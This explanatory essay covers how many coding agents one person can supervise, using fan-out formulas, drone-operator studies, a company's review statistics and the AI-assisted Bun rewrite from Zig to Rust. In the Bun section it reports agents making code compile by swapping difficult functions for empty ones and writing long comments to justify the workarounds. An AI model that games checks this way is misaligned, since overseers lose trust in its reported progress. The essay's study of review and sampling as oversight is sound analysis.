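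Two fast agents produce exactly as much as the six ordinary ones. At either speed, the developer spends two minutes starting a stretch of work that would take an ordinary agent 10 minutes. If each job takes ten such rounds, six ordinary agents finish six jobs in two hours and two fast agents finish two jobs in 40 minutes, so both teams finish three jobs an hour. With the fast agents, the firm gets each job in a third of the time, and the developer has two jobs to keep in mind instead of six.

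More reliable agents have the opposite effect on fan-out. Suppose the fast agents can do five times as much work before they need help, so they again run for 10 minutes. The last column of the table gives total output as the number of ordinary agents that would produce it working nonstop.

| Agents | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 | 5 |
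| Five times as fast | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 | 5 |
| Five times as fast and more reliable | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 | 25 |
| The same, but the developer reads everything | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 | 5 |

In the last row, each stretch contains five times as much work, so reading all of it takes five times as long and the gain disappears. More reliable agents raise output only if the developer can safely read a smaller share of their work.

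### Machines left waiting

The basic formula assumes that an operator attends to a machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding waiting time:

neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. If agents in the earlier example wait three minutes on average, fan-out falls from six to three. With the same wait, fan-out for the fast agents falls from two to 1.4.

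Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. On average, interactions lasted 82 seconds, waits in the queue lasted 35 seconds, and waits caused by problems the operator hadn't noticed lasted 264 seconds. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67%, depending on which planning software the operators used.

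The 36% reduction came with the most automated software, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, and everyone had exactly four drones, so the experiment is better evidence of how operators' attention fails than of how many drones a person can manage. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

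In the cited simulations, operators could control one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the machines did for themselves. Operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, each ordinary agent takes up two minutes of the developer's time in every 12. Six agents would keep the developer busy all the time, but the 70% limit allows only four, which take up 67%. Each fast agent takes up half of the developer's time, so the limit allows only one.

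Coding agents can end up waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives an example in which two agents stop at the same moment with questions for one person, and one of them needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Agents can sometimes find an answer in the project's tests or past discussions. An agent that asks anyway may delay another whose question only the person can answer. Faster agents have more reason to look first, because they can search more quickly but must wait just as long for a person to reply.

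Supervising a coding agent also takes more judgement than steering a robot around trees. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) adapts an older framework for supervising automation and notes that earlier systems mostly carried out goals or instructions people had specified. Coding agents decide much more about how to do a task, so the developer has to evaluate their approach as well as the result.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

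*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers produce much more and reviewers don't speed up. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

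| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI accounted for only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had made them about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

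For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers commented on 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the 310. The larger number of reviewers can explain most of that two-thirds increase. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 of the first 100 to about 99 of the 310.

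Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, 90% of the pull requests with a reviewer's comment were finished within about 63 hours of work starting on them. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review.

This had no obvious effect on quality. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and his colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Pull requests written with AI merged about as often as others by the same developer in the same month.

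These measures can't show much about quality, because lenient reviewers approve more changes and unnoticed faults don't lead to reverts. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but don't rule out a gradual decline. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

Human review is also less common elsewhere when developers rely heavily on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but less than 30% of those from contributors whom the study classes as operators of agent fleets. In projects that were active throughout, people reviewed 40% of the fleet operators' pull requests. The rate for these contributors was only about 50% in early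 2024, before coding agents came into use, so agents explain only part of the gap. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, ran far more agents than the fan-out formula seems to allow. Bun runs and packages JavaScript code, and it consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate it into another language, Rust, between 3 and 14 May 2026.

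Sumner set up about 50 workflows, automated loops in which agents write, review and correct code. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account isn't independent. But the programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, which indicates that Anthropic uses the new version of Bun in one of its main products.

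If each of the 64 agents had needed two minutes of Sumner's attention at a time, each would have had to work for 126 minutes between interactions. Sumner avoided this by supervising the workflows instead of the individual agents. At most four workflows ran at once, which kept him within the limit Graicunas recommended for human managers.

When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed the workflow instead of correcting the code himself. For example, when he wanted the whole program to compile, the agents achieved this by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and they wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He also tested the translation process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

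The finished pull request added just over a million lines. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read it. Sumner replaced most of that reading with automated tests and AI reviewers. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language other than Zig or Rust, so it worked for both the old and new versions. Two AI reviewers also examined every change. They were given the change without the writer's reasoning and told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner still read a lot of the code next to the original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

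The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents wrote the first draft of the 11-day rewrite in about two days. None of it worked yet, and most of the remaining time went on making it compile and pass the tests. Doubling only the drafting speed would have saved about one day.

Translating a program suits this method unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, as GCC did for Carlini's compiler. For a new product, developers have to decide what it should do before anyone can write tests.

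### What the automatic checks miss

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, faults in features that had worked before the translation. Neither the tests nor the AI reviewers caught them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line in the Zig version checked a condition and also updated a record of files. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler keeps in the version developers use for debugging but leaves out of the finished program, so the update was missing only from the finished program.

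In another case, an agent used a placeholder for a number and left a comment saying it would fill in the real value later. Nobody replaced the placeholder, so the maximum number of long file names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded. A human reader could easily have missed the first fault but might well have noticed the comment in the second.

Nineteen faults in a million lines is a small number, but it includes only those that people found in the eight weeks after the merge. Sumner also doesn't say how many faults the AI reviewers caught, so we can't calculate what share they missed.

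A second AI reviewer may add less than it seems to. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of faults will together miss only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but still 20% if they always overlook the same faults. Bun's reviewers and writers were all copies of Claude, so the reviewers may overlook the same faults.

AI review can also create work for people. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed checked whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid. The study doesn't support the idea that AI review removes review overload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bots submitted more and larger pull requests after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Making review easier may therefore lead to more changes that need review.

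A supervisor who can't read everything can read a random sample. This works well for mistakes that agents repeat. If the same fault occurs in 100 separate changes, a 5% sample has a 99% chance of including at least one, and the supervisor can then correct the workflow that produced it. A fault that occurs only once, such as Bun's placeholder, has a 5% chance of being in the sample. Copies of one model probably repeat many of their mistakes, which makes sampling more useful but AI reviewers less useful.

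Sampling also lets a supervisor estimate how often agents make faulty changes, however fast they work. If a supervisor who recognises every fault finds none in 300 randomly chosen changes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all changes are faulty. That holds whether the agents made 30,000 changes or 300,000. But 1% is 300 faulty changes in the first case and 3,000 in the second, and the sample doesn't show where they are. Some developers in *Level Up!* use AI to decide which changes most need their attention. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.
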